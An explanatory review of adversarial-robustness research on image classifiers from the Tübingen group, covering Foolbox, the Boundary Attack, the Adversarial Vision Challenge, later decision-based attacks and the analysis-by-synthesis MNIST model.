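# Foolbox, the Boundary Attack and related work on adversarial robustness from Tübingen

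## What is an adversarial example, and how does Foolbox measure robustness?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually by a small amount, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer or one that the attacker chose. Most research concerns image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed in 2013 that the change, called the perturbation, can be too faint for a person to see. Researchers have since published many attacks, which are procedures for finding adversarial examples, and many defenses, which are ways of building or training a model to withstand them.

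Researchers usually measure a perturbation's size with one of three distances. The L0 distance is the number of pixels that differ from the original. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any one pixel. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), turning a single pixel from black to white gives a distance of 1 by all three measures. Brightening each of 10,000 pixels by 0.01 gives an L0 distance of 10,000, an L2 distance of 1 and an L∞ distance of 0.01. A model can therefore resist perturbations that are small by one measure and fail badly on those that are small by another.

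Attacks also differ in the access they need. An attacker with white-box access knows everything about the model, including its parameters, and can compute its gradients, which measure how fast the model's error grows as each pixel changes. Gradient-based attacks use these gradients to choose the perturbation. Score-based attacks use only the scores, such as probabilities, that the model assigns to the classes, and decision-based attacks use only the model's final decision. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes an adversarial example on a substitute model and tries it on the real one.

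Jonas Rauber, Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge worked on these problems at the University of Tübingen in Germany. Bethge directs the Tübingen AI Center, a joint center of the university and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, according to the group's web page on *Foolbox native*. The group credit the center for funding in the chapter on their 2018 competition, but name other funders in the first Foolbox paper and the Boundary Attack paper.

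### The saturated networks

A successful attack shows that the model is vulnerable, but an attack may fail either because the model is robust or because the attack is too weak. The group ran into this ambiguity in early 2017 with a defense that *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks* (Nayebi and Ganguli, 2017) had proposed. The defense was meant to drive a network's internal units into saturation. A sigmoid unit, for instance, converts its input into a value between 0 and 1 along an S-shaped curve, and it is saturated when that value is on one of the curve's flat ends.

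In *Comment on Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, Brendel and Bethge (2017) trained a small three-layer network with the same kind of saturation. They attacked it with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every pixel by the same amount in whichever direction increases the model's error. The attack lowered an ordinary network's accuracy from 98% to 2.5%, but lowered the saturated network's accuracy only from 97.2% to 96.6%.

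They then found that more than 98% of the gradient elements in the saturated network were exactly zero. The rest were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than in the ordinary network, about the size of a rounding error. For 97.9% of the images, every element was zero, so FGSM added no perturbation and the network received the original image again.

Brendel and Bethge simply made the S-shaped curves less steep, which hardly changes the units' outputs but restores a usable gradient. They computed the perturbation on this modified copy and applied it to the original saturated network, whose accuracy fell to 1.7%. A similar adjustment reduced the accuracy of a network built from rectified linear units, another common type, from 98.0% under the naive attack to 8.4%.

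Researchers call this gradient masking. The gradients become useless to the attacker, but the adversarial examples still exist. Brendel and Bethge did not have Nayebi and Ganguli's code, so they could not rule out differences between the original networks and their reproduction. They did establish that the published test could not distinguish robustness from a numerical failure.

### How Foolbox works

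Foolbox, a Python package that appeared a few months later, was the group's practical answer. Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Foolbox*, cited the saturated networks as a reason not to rely on any single attack. They defined the robustness of a model in two steps:

ρ(x) = the smallest distance d(x, x + δ) over all perturbations δ that make x + δ adversarial

R = the average of ρ(x) over many inputs x

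The quantity ρ(x) is the minimum adversarial perturbation. Nobody can compute it exactly for a realistic network, so every attack gives only an upper bound. If an attack finds an adversarial example at distance 2.0, the true minimum is 2.0 or less.

The package splits the job into five parts.

- The model part wraps a network from any of six software frameworks and gives every attack the same operations, computing predictions and computing gradients.
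- The criterion fixes what counts as adversarial. It may be any wrong class, a particular target class, the right class dropping out of the top few, or a probability crossing a threshold.
- The distance measures the perturbation. Foolbox divides by the range of allowed pixel values, so that images stored as 0–255 and as 0–1 give comparable numbers.
- The attack takes an image and its label and searches for a nearby input that meets the criterion.
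- The adversarial object holds the result, with a record of the model, criterion and distance behind it and the size of the smallest perturbation so far. A user can pass it back to an attack to resume a long run.

One of Foolbox's model wrappers combines the predictions of one network with the gradients of another, which makes transfer attacks possible. Brendel and Bethge had used the same arrangement against the saturated networks.

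Every attack in Foolbox tries to return the smallest perturbation it can. In the usual form of FGSM, the user fixes a step size ε and learns only whether that step fools the model. According to its *Gradient-based attacks* documentation, Foolbox instead computes the gradient g once, at the original image x, tries x + ε·sign(g) for a series of step sizes between 0 and a maximum, and keeps the smallest ε that fools the model. The precision of the result depends on how closely the step sizes are spaced, and the release notes in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of Foolbox Native* include a later change to let FGSM handle smaller steps. When an attack has several settings, Foolbox tunes only some of them to save computing time.

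A perfect search along one direction still says nothing about the other directions. Rauber and colleagues therefore recommended running as many attacks as possible and keeping, for each image, the smallest perturbation that any of them found. Suppose two attacks on the same model give these distances:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
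| Attack B | 2.0 | 1.5 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Smaller of the two | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

Each attack alone gives a median of 2.0, so reporting the better of the two medians still gives 2.0. Taking the smaller perturbation for each image lowers the median to 1.5. This helps because the attacks fail on different images. It does not help if they all fail for the same reason, as a set of naive gradient attacks would on a saturated network.

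The 2017 definition averages the distances across images, but an attack that finds nothing on even one image returns an infinite distance for it, which makes the average infinite. An example in Foolbox's documentation instead prints the median distance, the number of failed attacks, and the number of images that the model misclassifies without any perturbation, which have distance 0.

Two laboratories can compare such numbers only if they ran the same attacks. According to the 2017 paper, users should report the version of Foolbox, the input images, the attacks, any settings that differ from the defaults, the criterion and the distance. The version number has three parts. A change in the first part breaks compatibility with older code, a change in the second may alter benchmark results, and a change in the third should not alter them, so results are comparable when the first two parts match.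 Later releases followed this rule less strictly. Versions 3.3.2 and 3.3.3 each changed only the third part, but 3.3.2 added new attacks and 3.3.3 fixed the AdamPGD attack, which had not been using the Adam optimizer, so it is safer to report the whole version number.

CleverHans, an earlier library of the same kind, supported only the TensorFlow framework. Foolbox added support for the other main frameworks, offered more than 15 attacks through a uniform interface, and let users choose the criterion. Several of these attacks need no gradients, including the group's own Boundary Attack.

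### The 2020 rewrite and the state of the software

The first version of Foolbox gave up speed for flexibility. It passed data between frameworks through NumPy, a numerical library that runs on the main processor, while the networks ran on graphics cards. Rauber, Bethge and Brendel (2020) explain in *EagerPy* that each exchange copied memory from one device to the other and back, and that many calculations then ran on the slower device. EagerPy is a thin layer that leaves the data where it is and translates each operation into the framework's own command.

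The group rewrote every attack on top of it. In *Foolbox Native*, Rauber, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) presented the result, version 3, as the first library that was both fast and independent of the framework. They wrote that ART was as flexible as the old Foolbox but had the same performance penalty, while AdverTorch had gained speed by supporting only PyTorch. Version 3 also processes images in batches throughout. The paper contains no timings. The developers call version 3 "much faster" than versions 1 and 2 on PyPI's *Foolbox* page, but they don't give a figure.

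Development has since almost stopped. In June 2026 Ecosyste.ms listed the latest release, version 3.3.4, as more than two years old and counted no commits to the code in the preceding year. People still use the package, and the same listing shows 13,827 downloads in a month. The versions the developers say they tested with, such as PyTorch 1.10.1, are now old.

A faulty attack makes every model look more robust, so it matters whether Foolbox implements its attacks well. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks, taken from six libraries and from the original authors' code. Each could make at most 2,000 forward and backward passes through the model per image. The score compares the perturbations an attack finds with the smallest found for each image by any attack in the benchmark, and 100% means the attack matched this minimum on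 every image.

Some of Foolbox's attacks scored near the top and others near the bottom. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs in ten classes, its version of the L2 attack DDN tied with other implementations for the top score, 92.9%. Its iterative version of FGSM reached 94.6% under L∞, compared with 97.6% for the best attack. But its DeepFool scored only 46.8% under L∞, and its implementation of the Brendel & Bethge attack, a later method from the same group, scored 32.0%. Another Foolbox attack crashed.

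Some of these low scores need qualification. DeepFool stopped after about 257 of its 2,000 passes, so it used little of its budget to shrink the perturbation. The Brendel & Bethge attack found an adversarial example on only 42.9% of images even with no limit on the perturbation's size. An attack should almost always succeed under that condition, so the fault probably lies in the code or in how the benchmark ran it, and the result is poor evidence about the method.

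Cinà and colleagues found the best-scoring implementations mostly in AdvLib, Foolbox and the original authors' repositories, and less often in ART, CleverHans or DeepRobust. They also confirmed an old complaint made in the Foolbox paper, that implementations of the same attack are not interchangeable. One L1 attack scored 90.9% in its authors' code but about 26% in ART, because ART's default of five random starts instead of one used up the allowance of passes.

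### Minimum distance or fixed budget

Most of the field settled on a different measure, robust accuracy. This is the share of images that a model still classifies correctly when the attacker may use any perturbation up to a fixed size, called the budget. RobustBench, the best-known public ranking of defenses, reports robust accuracy at one budget for each distance measure. For CIFAR-10, the budget is 0.5 under L2 and 8/255, or 8 of the 255 brightness steps, under L∞. RobustBench measures robust accuracy with AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020. AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence and has no settings for the user to adjust.

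Measuring robust accuracy with a fixed budget and fixed attacks has several advantages. The budget defines what the attacker may do, and robust accuracy measures how often the model stays correct under that limit. Many defenses use adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples, typically up to some chosen size, so it is natural to test them at that size. Fixing the attacks leaves little room for choosing convenient ones. A failed attack also has a limited effect on robust accuracy, because the image counts as one more correct classification (perhaps wrongly), whereas in an average of distances it counts as infinity.

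The argument for minimum distances is that they contain more information than robust accuracy at a single budget. Given one distance per image, the robust accuracy at any budget is the share of images whose distance exceeds that budget. If accuracy is reported at only one budget, the choice of budget can change which model looks more robust. Take the model from the example above, with minimum distances of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0, and a second model with minimum distances of 1.1, 1.2 and 5.0. At a budget of 1.05, the first model is robust on two images and the second on all three. At 1.25, the first is still robust on two, but the second on only one. At 2.5, the first is robust on none and the second is still robust on one.

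Minimum distances alone do not show which model is more robust. The first model has the higher median (1.5 against 1.2), but the second has the higher average (about 2.4 against 1.5), entirely because of one image. The curve gives a better comparison, and the 2019 guide that Brendel and Rauber co-wrote recommends reporting it in full. Foolbox has moved toward this practice. An example script for version 3 on GitHub runs an L∞ attack at thirteen budgets and prints the robust accuracy at each.

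### Adversarial Frontiers

In *Adversarial Frontiers* (July 2026), Scionis, Melis and colleagues asked how to approximate the first Foolbox paper's measure, the smallest perturbation that any attack in a pool finds for each image, with a limited number of queries (forward or backward passes). Their pool holds seven minimum-distance attacks. Most can restart from random points, and all can target each of the nine most likely wrong classes in turn. Because running everything takes many queries, a greedy procedure allocates them step by step, always to the attack that brings the largest improvement per additional query. The researchers chose the allocation on 17 defenses and tested it on 13 others, from CIFAR-10 and the larger photograph collection ImageNet, with 1,000 images per model.

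The table gives the results on the 13 held-out defenses with 12,000 queries per image. A lower robust accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Distance | Matches or beats AutoAttack over the whole curve | Matches or beats it at the standard budget | Mean robust accuracy relative to AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| L2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
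| L∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

The comparison at the standard budget is more reliable than the one across budgets. AutoAttack does not produce curves, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets and joined the points with straight lines. Where the true curve falls below those lines, AutoAttack looks weaker than it is. At the standard budget, the new ensembles are clearly stronger under L2. On one ImageNet model they cut the measured robust accuracy from 20.3% to 15.5%, so AutoAttack's figure was nearly five points too high. Under L∞, the distance the field has studied most, AutoAttack is slightly stronger. It also often needs fewer queries, between 192 and 7,006 per image on the held-out models.

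The stronger argument against using a single budget is that rankings change with the budget. When Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack at a range of budgets, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defenses moved by at least five places under L2, and all ten ImageNet defenses moved by at least two under L∞. Two CIFAR-10 models show the same pattern as the toy example. At the standard L2 budget, a model by Wang and colleagues still classifies 70.3% of images correctly, compared with 58.9% for one by Maini and colleagues. Their curves cross at larger budgets, and Maini's model scores slightly higher over the whole range, 60.4 to 59.5.

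Those last two numbers are values of a new index, which expresses the area under a model's curve as a percentage of the area for an imaginary best defense. On each image, this defense has the largest minimum distance of any model in the pool. The area under a curve equals the average minimum distance, so the index is a normalized form of the 2017 measure R. It has the same weakness as R, because a few very resistant images can outweigh many fragile ones. A user who knows what perturbation size matters will learn more from the curve at that size.

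Scionis and colleagues note that their frontier is only the best result from this particular pool of attacks, all of which are white-box and gradient-based. They do not claim to faithfully evaluate defenses that obscure their gradients. A network like the saturated ones of 2017 could defeat all seven attacks, so they suggest adding attacks that work without gradients.

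## How well can an attack work when it sees only the model's answers?

FGSM failed on the saturated networks because their gradients had vanished, a problem that can't affect an attack that never uses gradients. In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) went further and argued for attacks that use only the model's final answer. Their Boundary Attack was the first of this kind to work on large networks and natural photographs.

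They argued that a defender can easily block the other kinds of attack. Masking the gradients stops gradient-based attacks. Score-based attacks estimate the gradient by changing the input slightly and comparing the scores, so adding randomness to the model or making the scores flat around each image spoils the estimate. Transfer attacks usually require some knowledge of the training data, and a defender can train against adversarial examples made on several substitute models. That defense had withstood nearly every attack in a 2017 competition. A decision-based attack needs only the model's answer, which a useful model has to give. It also suits many deployed systems, such as face identification or speech recognition, where an outsider sees only the final decision.

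Simple decision-based attacks already existed. One such attack moves away from an image in a random direction until the model's answer changes, but its perturbations are orders of magnitude larger than those from gradient-based attacks.

### The Boundary Attack

Most earlier attacks start at the original image and move away from it until the model errs. The Boundary Attack starts from an input that the model already misclassifies and moves toward the original. In an untargeted attack, where any wrong class will do, the starting point is random noise. In a targeted attack, which must produce one particular class, it is a real image of that class. The attack then repeats three operations:

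1. Draw a random step, scale it to a fraction δ of the current distance from the original, and project the result onto a sphere around the original, so that the distance stays the same.
2. Query the model, and discard the step if the new point is no longer adversarial.
3. Otherwise move toward the original by a fraction ε of the distance and query again. Keep the new point only if it is still adversarial.

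If the current distance is 10 and ε is 1%, an accepted step reduces the distance to 9.9, and 100 accepted steps reduce it to about 3.7 (10 × 0.99¹⁰⁰). Rejected steps use up queries without reducing the distance.

The attack adjusts both step sizes as it goes. Up close, the boundary between the right answer and the wrong ones looks flat, so a random sideways step from a point on it is equally likely to land on either side, and about half of these steps should succeed. If far fewer do, the steps are too large for the boundary to look flat, and the attack reduces δ. If half or more do, it increases δ. It adjusts the inward fraction ε in the same way, using the success rate of the inward steps. This fraction has to shrink as the walk nears the original, and the attack has converged when ε approaches zero.

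The end point need not be the closest adversarial example. Ten runs on one image ended in two distinct places, though at similar distances.

### How it compared with gradient-based attacks

Brendel and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and three ImageNet networks. They also ran FGSM and two other attacks. DeepFool repeatedly approximates the model by a linear one and steps to the nearest class boundary, while the Carlini & Wagner attack is a slower iterative optimization. The table gives the median squared L2 distance divided by the number of values in the image, where smaller is better for the attacker.

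| Attack | MNIST (×10⁻³) | CIFAR-10 (×10⁻⁶) | VGG-19 (×10⁻⁷) | ResNet-50 (×10⁻⁷) | Inception-v3 (×10⁻⁷) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 42 | 25 | 10 | 10 | 9.7 |
| DeepFool | 4.3 | 5.8 | 1.9 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Carlini & Wagner | 2.2 | 7.5 | 5.7 | 2.2 | 0.76 |
| Boundary Attack | 3.6 | 5.6 | 2.9 | 1.0 | 0.65 |

The Boundary Attack came first on CIFAR-10 and second on the other four networks, where its perturbations were 12% to 28% longer than the best ones in ordinary L2 distance. The scores are squared distances, so they make these gaps look larger. The comparison may slightly favor the Boundary Attack, because the group left the Carlini & Wagner attack at its default settings. Better settings might have helped, since Carlini & Wagner lost to DeepFool, which needs much less computation, on four of the five networks. In targeted attacks, Carlini & Wagner did better than the Boundary Attack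 on all three networks tested, with scores of 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ against 9.9 × 10⁻⁶ on VGG-19.

The Boundary Attack needed many more queries than gradient-based attacks. Averaged over 20 images on ResNet-50, DeepFool used about 7 forward passes (predictions) and 37 backward passes (gradients), Carlini & Wagner used 16,000 of each, and the Boundary Attack used 1.2 million forward passes and no backward passes. Most of the Boundary Attack's queries only refine the result. In one targeted example, the attack started from a picture of a Dalmatian and moved toward a picture of a cat. After about 10,000 queries, people could see no trace of the dog, but the model still answered "Dalmatian".

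### Defensive distillation and Clarifai

The group then tried the attack on a defense known to mask gradients. Defensive distillation, proposed by Nicolas Papernot and colleagues, changes the softmax, the function that converts a network's raw scores z into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A high temperature T makes the probabilities less extreme. The defender trains one network at a high temperature, trains a second on the first one's probabilities at the same temperature, and uses the second at T = 1. If the raw scores of two classes differ by 40, the higher-scoring class has a probability of 88% at T = 20. At T = 1, the other class has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, so a computer rounds the higher-scoring class's probability to exactly 1 and the gradient of the error vanishes.

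Distillation had reduced the success rate of gradient-based attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5%. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner brought it back to almost 100% by attacking the raw class scores instead of the probabilities. The Boundary Attack needed no such adjustment. FGSM failed on both distilled networks, while the Boundary Attack's score, a squared distance, rose only from 3.6 × 10⁻³ to 4.2 × 10⁻³ on MNIST and from 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ on CIFAR-10. Brendel and colleagues call the sizes "fairly similar", which understates the change on CIFAR-10, where the score more than doubled and the distance itself grew by about half. But the perturbations were still tiny, so distillation had provided little of the promised protection.

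They also attacked two commercial models from Clarifai, one that recognizes more than 500 brands and one that recognizes more than 10,000 celebrities. The service returned names with confidence scores, but the group gave the attack only the name. For a few images, such as the Shell and SAP logos, the perturbations were as small as on ImageNet. Most perturbations had scores between 10⁻³ and 10⁻², at least 10,000 times larger than on ImageNet. That is a typical change of 8 to 25 of the 255 brightness steps per pixel, and the noise was slightly visible in some pictures. The experiment showed that the attack works on a model whose workings are secret. It is weaker evidence that such models are as fragile as the public ones, because the group showed only five images for each model and gave no overall success rate.

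### The Adversarial Vision Challenge

An attack that needs more than a million queries per image is impractical against a service that charges for queries or limits their number. In 2018 the group and colleagues from institutions including Google Brain and the Swiss university EPFL organized a competition at the NeurIPS conference and limited attackers to 1,000 queries per image.

Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2020) explain in *Adversarial Vision Challenge* that two earlier projects shaped their challenge. In the NIPS (now NeurIPS) 2017 contest, attackers could not query the models at all and had to submit examples that might fool as many of them as possible. Resisting such generic examples is much easier than resisting an attack aimed at one model. The group's own Robust Vision Benchmark, running since August 2017, gave attackers both scores and gradients, which was useful for measuring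 robustness but unrealistic as a security scenario. The challenge let attackers query each model but returned only its decision.

The models classified images from Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of 64-by-64-pixel images. Defenses, untargeted attacks and targeted attacks had separate tracks. Each model had to be deterministic, always giving the same answer to the same input, and stateless, treating each image independently of earlier ones. The organizers wanted to stop models from memorizing the clean images and recognizing altered copies. A model also had to answer within 40 milliseconds.

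To score a model, the organizers took the smallest L2 perturbation that any of the top five attacks found for each image, as the Foolbox paper recommends, and then took the median over the images. An attack's score was its median perturbation over all images and the top five models. When an attack failed on an image, the organizers used the distance from that image to a plain gray one.

The scoring was circular, because scores depended on which entries were in the top five and also determined the top five. Running 100 attacks against 100 models on 200 images would have settled this, but it would have taken two billion queries, or up to 925 days on one graphics processor. The organizers instead ran elimination rounds. They compared all entries on 10 images, dropped the worse half, compared the rest on 20, and continued until ten models and ten attacks remained for a full test. This reduced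 the maximum to 82 days.

More than 3,000 submissions arrived:

| Track | Participants | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defenses | 352 | Petuum-CMU | Wilson | JeromeR |
| Untargeted attacks | 96 | JeromeR | csy530216 | Petuum-CMU |
| Targeted attacks | 63 | Petuum-CMU | ttbrunner | JeromeR |

The 2017 contest had attracted 107, 91 and 65 teams in the corresponding tracks, according to the competition proposal, *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2018). Nearly all the growth was therefore among defenses.

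### Why substitute models won

An image in the challenge has 12,288 values (64 × 64 pixels in three colors), and a random walk through that many dimensions makes little progress in 1,000 queries. In *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019), Jianbo Chen, Michael Jordan and Martin Wainwright ran the Boundary Attack on an ImageNet ResNet-50 and measured a median L2 distance of 36.9 after 1,000 queries and 2.7 after 20,000. A substitute model can provide a good direction at once, and computing gradients on it requires no queries to the real model.

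JeromeR, a team of two from Montreal, ran two gradient-based attacks on eleven substitute models to find directions in which to perturb an image. Along each direction they searched for the point where the real model's answer changed, then refined the best result with the Boundary Attack. Directions from adversarially trained substitutes reached the boundary sooner. The method often failed to reach a target class, and the team's targeted entry then returned a training image of that class. Petuum-CMU used substitutes without the Boundary Attack. They ran three gradient-based attacks from Foolbox on their own robust networks and kept the smallest perturbation that fooled the real model.

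The runners-up stayed closer to the Boundary Attack but restricted or biased its random steps. The team csy530216 started from an example transferred from a substitute model, then drew noise on a 10-by-10 grid and enlarged it to cover the middle of the image, which cut the search from 12,288 dimensions to 300. Their attack also favored directions that had succeeded before. The team ttbrunner used smooth noise patterns and tilted each step slightly toward the gradient of a substitute. Ttbrunner took its substitutes from the organizers' baseline models, while most other teams had carefully trained their own.

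The winning defense, also by Petuum-CMU, used a form of adversarial training called TRADES. Ordinary adversarial training teaches the network the correct label for each perturbed image. TRADES minimizes a sum of two terms instead:

ℓ(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max ℓ(f(x), f(x′)), with the maximum over all x′ within a distance ε of x

Here f(x) is the network's output, y is the correct label and ℓ measures disagreement. The left-hand term rewards correct answers on clean images. The right-hand term penalizes the network if its output changes between an image and the most damaging nearby version of it, which pushes the boundary away from the training images. Each training round adds a little noise to an image, takes several gradient steps to make the two outputs differ as much as possible, and then updates the network to reduce the sum. A smaller λ gives more weight to robustness but usually lowers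 accuracy on clean images. The entry combined three networks trained this way.

With 1,000 queries, the competition's winning attacks came much closer to the strength of white-box gradient attacks than the baselines had. The winning defenses were also far more robust than the baseline models under the contest rules. But when the organizers gave four gradient-based attacks full access to the same defenses, Brendel and colleagues report that the improvement carried over only "to a small extent". Much of the measured gain in robustness therefore depended on the limits placed on the attackers.

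### Adding gradients to the walk

When a tester does have full access, the walk along the boundary can use gradients too. Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, replaced the random steps with calculated ones. (This is the Brendel & Bethge attack whose Foolbox implementation scored badly in AttackBench.) It starts from an image of another class and finds the boundary by binary search. At the boundary, it computes the gradient of the gap between the two classes' scores, which shows how the boundary is tilted. It then solves a small optimization problem for the step that brings the point as close as possible to the original, under three constraints:

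- every pixel stays within the valid range;
- the new point lies on the boundary, as far as the gradient can predict;
- the step is short enough for that prediction to be trustworthy.

The group argued that gradients are most likely to be reliable near the boundary. Attacks that start at the original image may have to cross regions where the gradients are useless.

They tested the method on six networks, five of them defended, and tuned the competing attacks extensively. On an adversarially trained MNIST network, the median L2 perturbation was 1.15, compared with 1.59 for DDN and 3.24 for Carlini & Wagner. On other networks the gain was small (0.72 against 0.73 for DDN on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network). The L2 version generally came close to its final result after 10 to 20 queries. On an undefended ResNet-50 it reached a median of 0.13. The original Boundary Attack's score on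 that architecture converts to about 0.12 and took 1.2 million predictions. The test images differed, but the comparison shows roughly how much information a gradient provides.

### Fewer queries without gradients

HopSkipJumpAttack estimates the gradient using only the model's decisions. At a point on the boundary, it sends the model at least 100 slightly different copies of the image, notes which ones are adversarial, and averages the directions of the changes, weighted by those results. It then steps in the averaged direction and returns to the boundary by binary search. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, *HopSkipJumpAttack* gives a median distance of 2.3 after 5,000 queries, smaller than the Boundary Attack reached with 20,000.

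The distance to the original input does not shrink while an attack spends queries estimating a gradient. Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2020), in *SurFree*, therefore spent no queries on gradients. Their attack picks a random plane through the original and the current point and tries points on a circle whose diameter is the line between them. If the boundary is flat, the closest adversarial point in that plane lies on this circle. According to *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, SurFree reduced the distance faster than two other attacks, especially in the first 750 queries.

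Xu, Cheng and colleagues ran many of these methods on the same 1,000 ImageNet images in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025). Their own attack, ARS-OPT, uses momentum from earlier steps to find the direction of the nearest boundary faster. The table shows mean L2 distances for untargeted attacks on the network Inception-v4. The attacks QEBA and CGBA-H date from 2020 and 2023.

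| Attack | Help used | 2,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJumpAttack | none | 44.5 | 11.7 |
| SurFree | none | 38.5 | 13.8 |
| ARS-OPT | none | 46.6 | 9.3 |
| QEBA | fewer dimensions | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| CGBA-H | fewer dimensions | 15.1 | 4.1 |
| ARS-OPT-S | fewer dimensions | 25.0 | 3.9 |
| PARS-OPT | two substitute models | 9.9 | 3.1 |

The largest gains come from two techniques the 2018 teams had used, a smaller search space and gradients from substitute models. Momentum matters less here, and without substitutes the new method does not beat QEBA. It did better on a second network, a Swin Transformer, where ARS-OPT-S reached 4.0 after 10,000 queries, compared with 7.0 for QEBA.

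Other recent attacks fix an L∞ limit and count how often they succeed within it, so their query counts are not directly comparable with the 1.2 million. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes DPAttack. It starts with a blocky pattern derived from the image's frequencies, which requires no queries, and then reverses the sign of whole patches to bring the boundary closer. With a limit of 0.05, about 13 brightness steps, it fooled a ResNet-50 on 66% of images within 100 queries and on 97.5% within 1,000. Against image-labeling services from Google, Imagga, Baidu and Tencent, it succeeded on 75% to 100% of images with a median of 21 to 23 queries.

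The services could respond by keeping a record of queries, which the rules of the challenge forbade. Decision-based attacks send many nearly identical images, up to tens of thousands according to *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026). A detector called Blacklight looks for such repetition. In tests by Liu and colleagues, it caught nearly every run of the older attacks, on average within about a dozen queries. It never caught a version of DPAttack with added random noise, and that version still fooled the model on 43% of images within 100 queries. Blacklight ran at its standard settings, so its designers may still find a way to counter the noise.

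Targeted attacks remain harder. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) takes an image of the desired class, makes varied copies of it, and uses one query per copy to test whether the direction toward that copy leads to the class. Within 5,000 queries, it succeeded on 81% of CIFAR-10 images at a perturbation limit of 0.03. On ImageNet it succeeded on 40%, at a noticeable limit of 0.2, or 51 brightness steps. That rate rose to 77% with 30 example images of the target class instead of one.

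GuidedRay succeeded on only 5.7% of images against CIFAR-10 networks defended by adversarial training or TRADES, and the four rival attacks succeeded on at most 1.3%. Those networks may well be more robust, but the earlier attacks' failures were weak evidence of that, because GuidedRay succeeded more than four times as often as the best of them.

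## Did the group's own model for handwritten digits resist attack?

In 2018 researchers knew of only one defense that had clearly survived independent testing, a form of adversarial training. The best-known network trained this way classified MNIST digits. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained it on examples from projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes many small gradient steps and moves the image back whenever a step exceeds the allowed limit. The network classified 89.3% of images correctly under the strongest attack they tried, with an L∞ limit of 0.3 on pixel values from 0 to 1.

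Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) argued in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* that MNIST was still far from solved. They found several weaknesses in Madry's network and proposed their own model, which recognizes a digit by trying to generate it.

### The case against the adversarially trained network

Madry and colleagues had also attacked their network with an L2 version of PGD, and their curves showed a median perturbation above 5. In the Tübingen tests on the same network, DeepFool gave a median of 9.0 and an iterative gradient attack gave 4.8. The Boundary Attack, which uses only the model's predictions, gave a median of 1.4, close to the 1.1 of an undefended network. Gradient-based attacks alone would have made the network seem extremely robust under L2.

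Madry and colleagues accepted this in a later version of their paper. Their network had learned to threshold its input pixels, and they suspect that these thresholds mask the gradient. They add that the original result was implausible because an L2 perturbation of 4.5 can change which digit a person sees. But they maintain that the network resists L2 attacks better than an ordinary one, and the Tübingen figures support this. With an L2 budget of 1.5, it kept 35% accuracy, while the undefended network kept 8%. Schott and colleagues therefore call the network "highly susceptible" under L2 in their published abstract, and claim that it is worse than undefended networks only under L0, where the median attack had to change 4 pixels, compared with 9 for the undefended network.

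They also claim that Madry's network performs "not much better than simple input binarization", or rounding every pixel to black or white. Most MNIST pixels are already nearly black or nearly white, so rounding erases most changes smaller than 0.5. An ordinary network with this rounding step had a median L∞ distance of 0.34, the same as Madry's. But under perturbations of up to 0.3, its accuracy was only 64%, compared with 88% for Madry's. The claim therefore holds for the median distance but understates the accuracy of Madry's network under attack.

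The group also started from random noise and changed it until a network's confidence in a chosen digit reached 90%. With both Madry's network and an ordinary one, this produced images that no person would recognize as a digit.

### Recognizing a digit by generating it

Schott and colleagues would count MNIST as solved once a model reached at least 99% accuracy and its adversarial examples looked to people as if they could belong to either class. Their proposal, analysis by synthesis (ABS), learns what each digit looks like and then asks which digit best explains a given image. It rests on Bayes' rule:

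p(y | x) ∝ p(x | y) · p(y)

Here p(y | x) is the probability that image x shows digit y, p(y) is how common the digit is, and p(x | y) is how likely the digit is to produce image x. Estimating p(x | y) is the hard part, and ABS does it with ten variational autoencoders, each trained on the images of one digit. Each has an encoder, which compresses an image into a code z of eight numbers, and a generator G, which turns a code back into an image.

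To classify an image, ABS does the following for every digit:

1. It tries 8,000 random codes and keeps the one that best explains the image.
2. It improves this code with 50 gradient steps.
3. It gives the digit a score based on how closely the generated image matches the input, with a penalty for unusual codes.

Leaving out constants, the score is

score(y) = max over z of [ −‖G(z) − x‖² / (2σ²) − penalty(z) ]

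where G is the generator for digit y, ‖G(z) − x‖ is the L2 distance between the generated image and the input, and σ sets how much mismatch the model tolerates. The digit with the highest score wins.

ABS uses its encoder only during training, because the encoder is itself a neural network that an attacker could fool. Without it, ABS needs 80,000 random codes and 500 gradient steps to find a code for each image, instead of a single pass.

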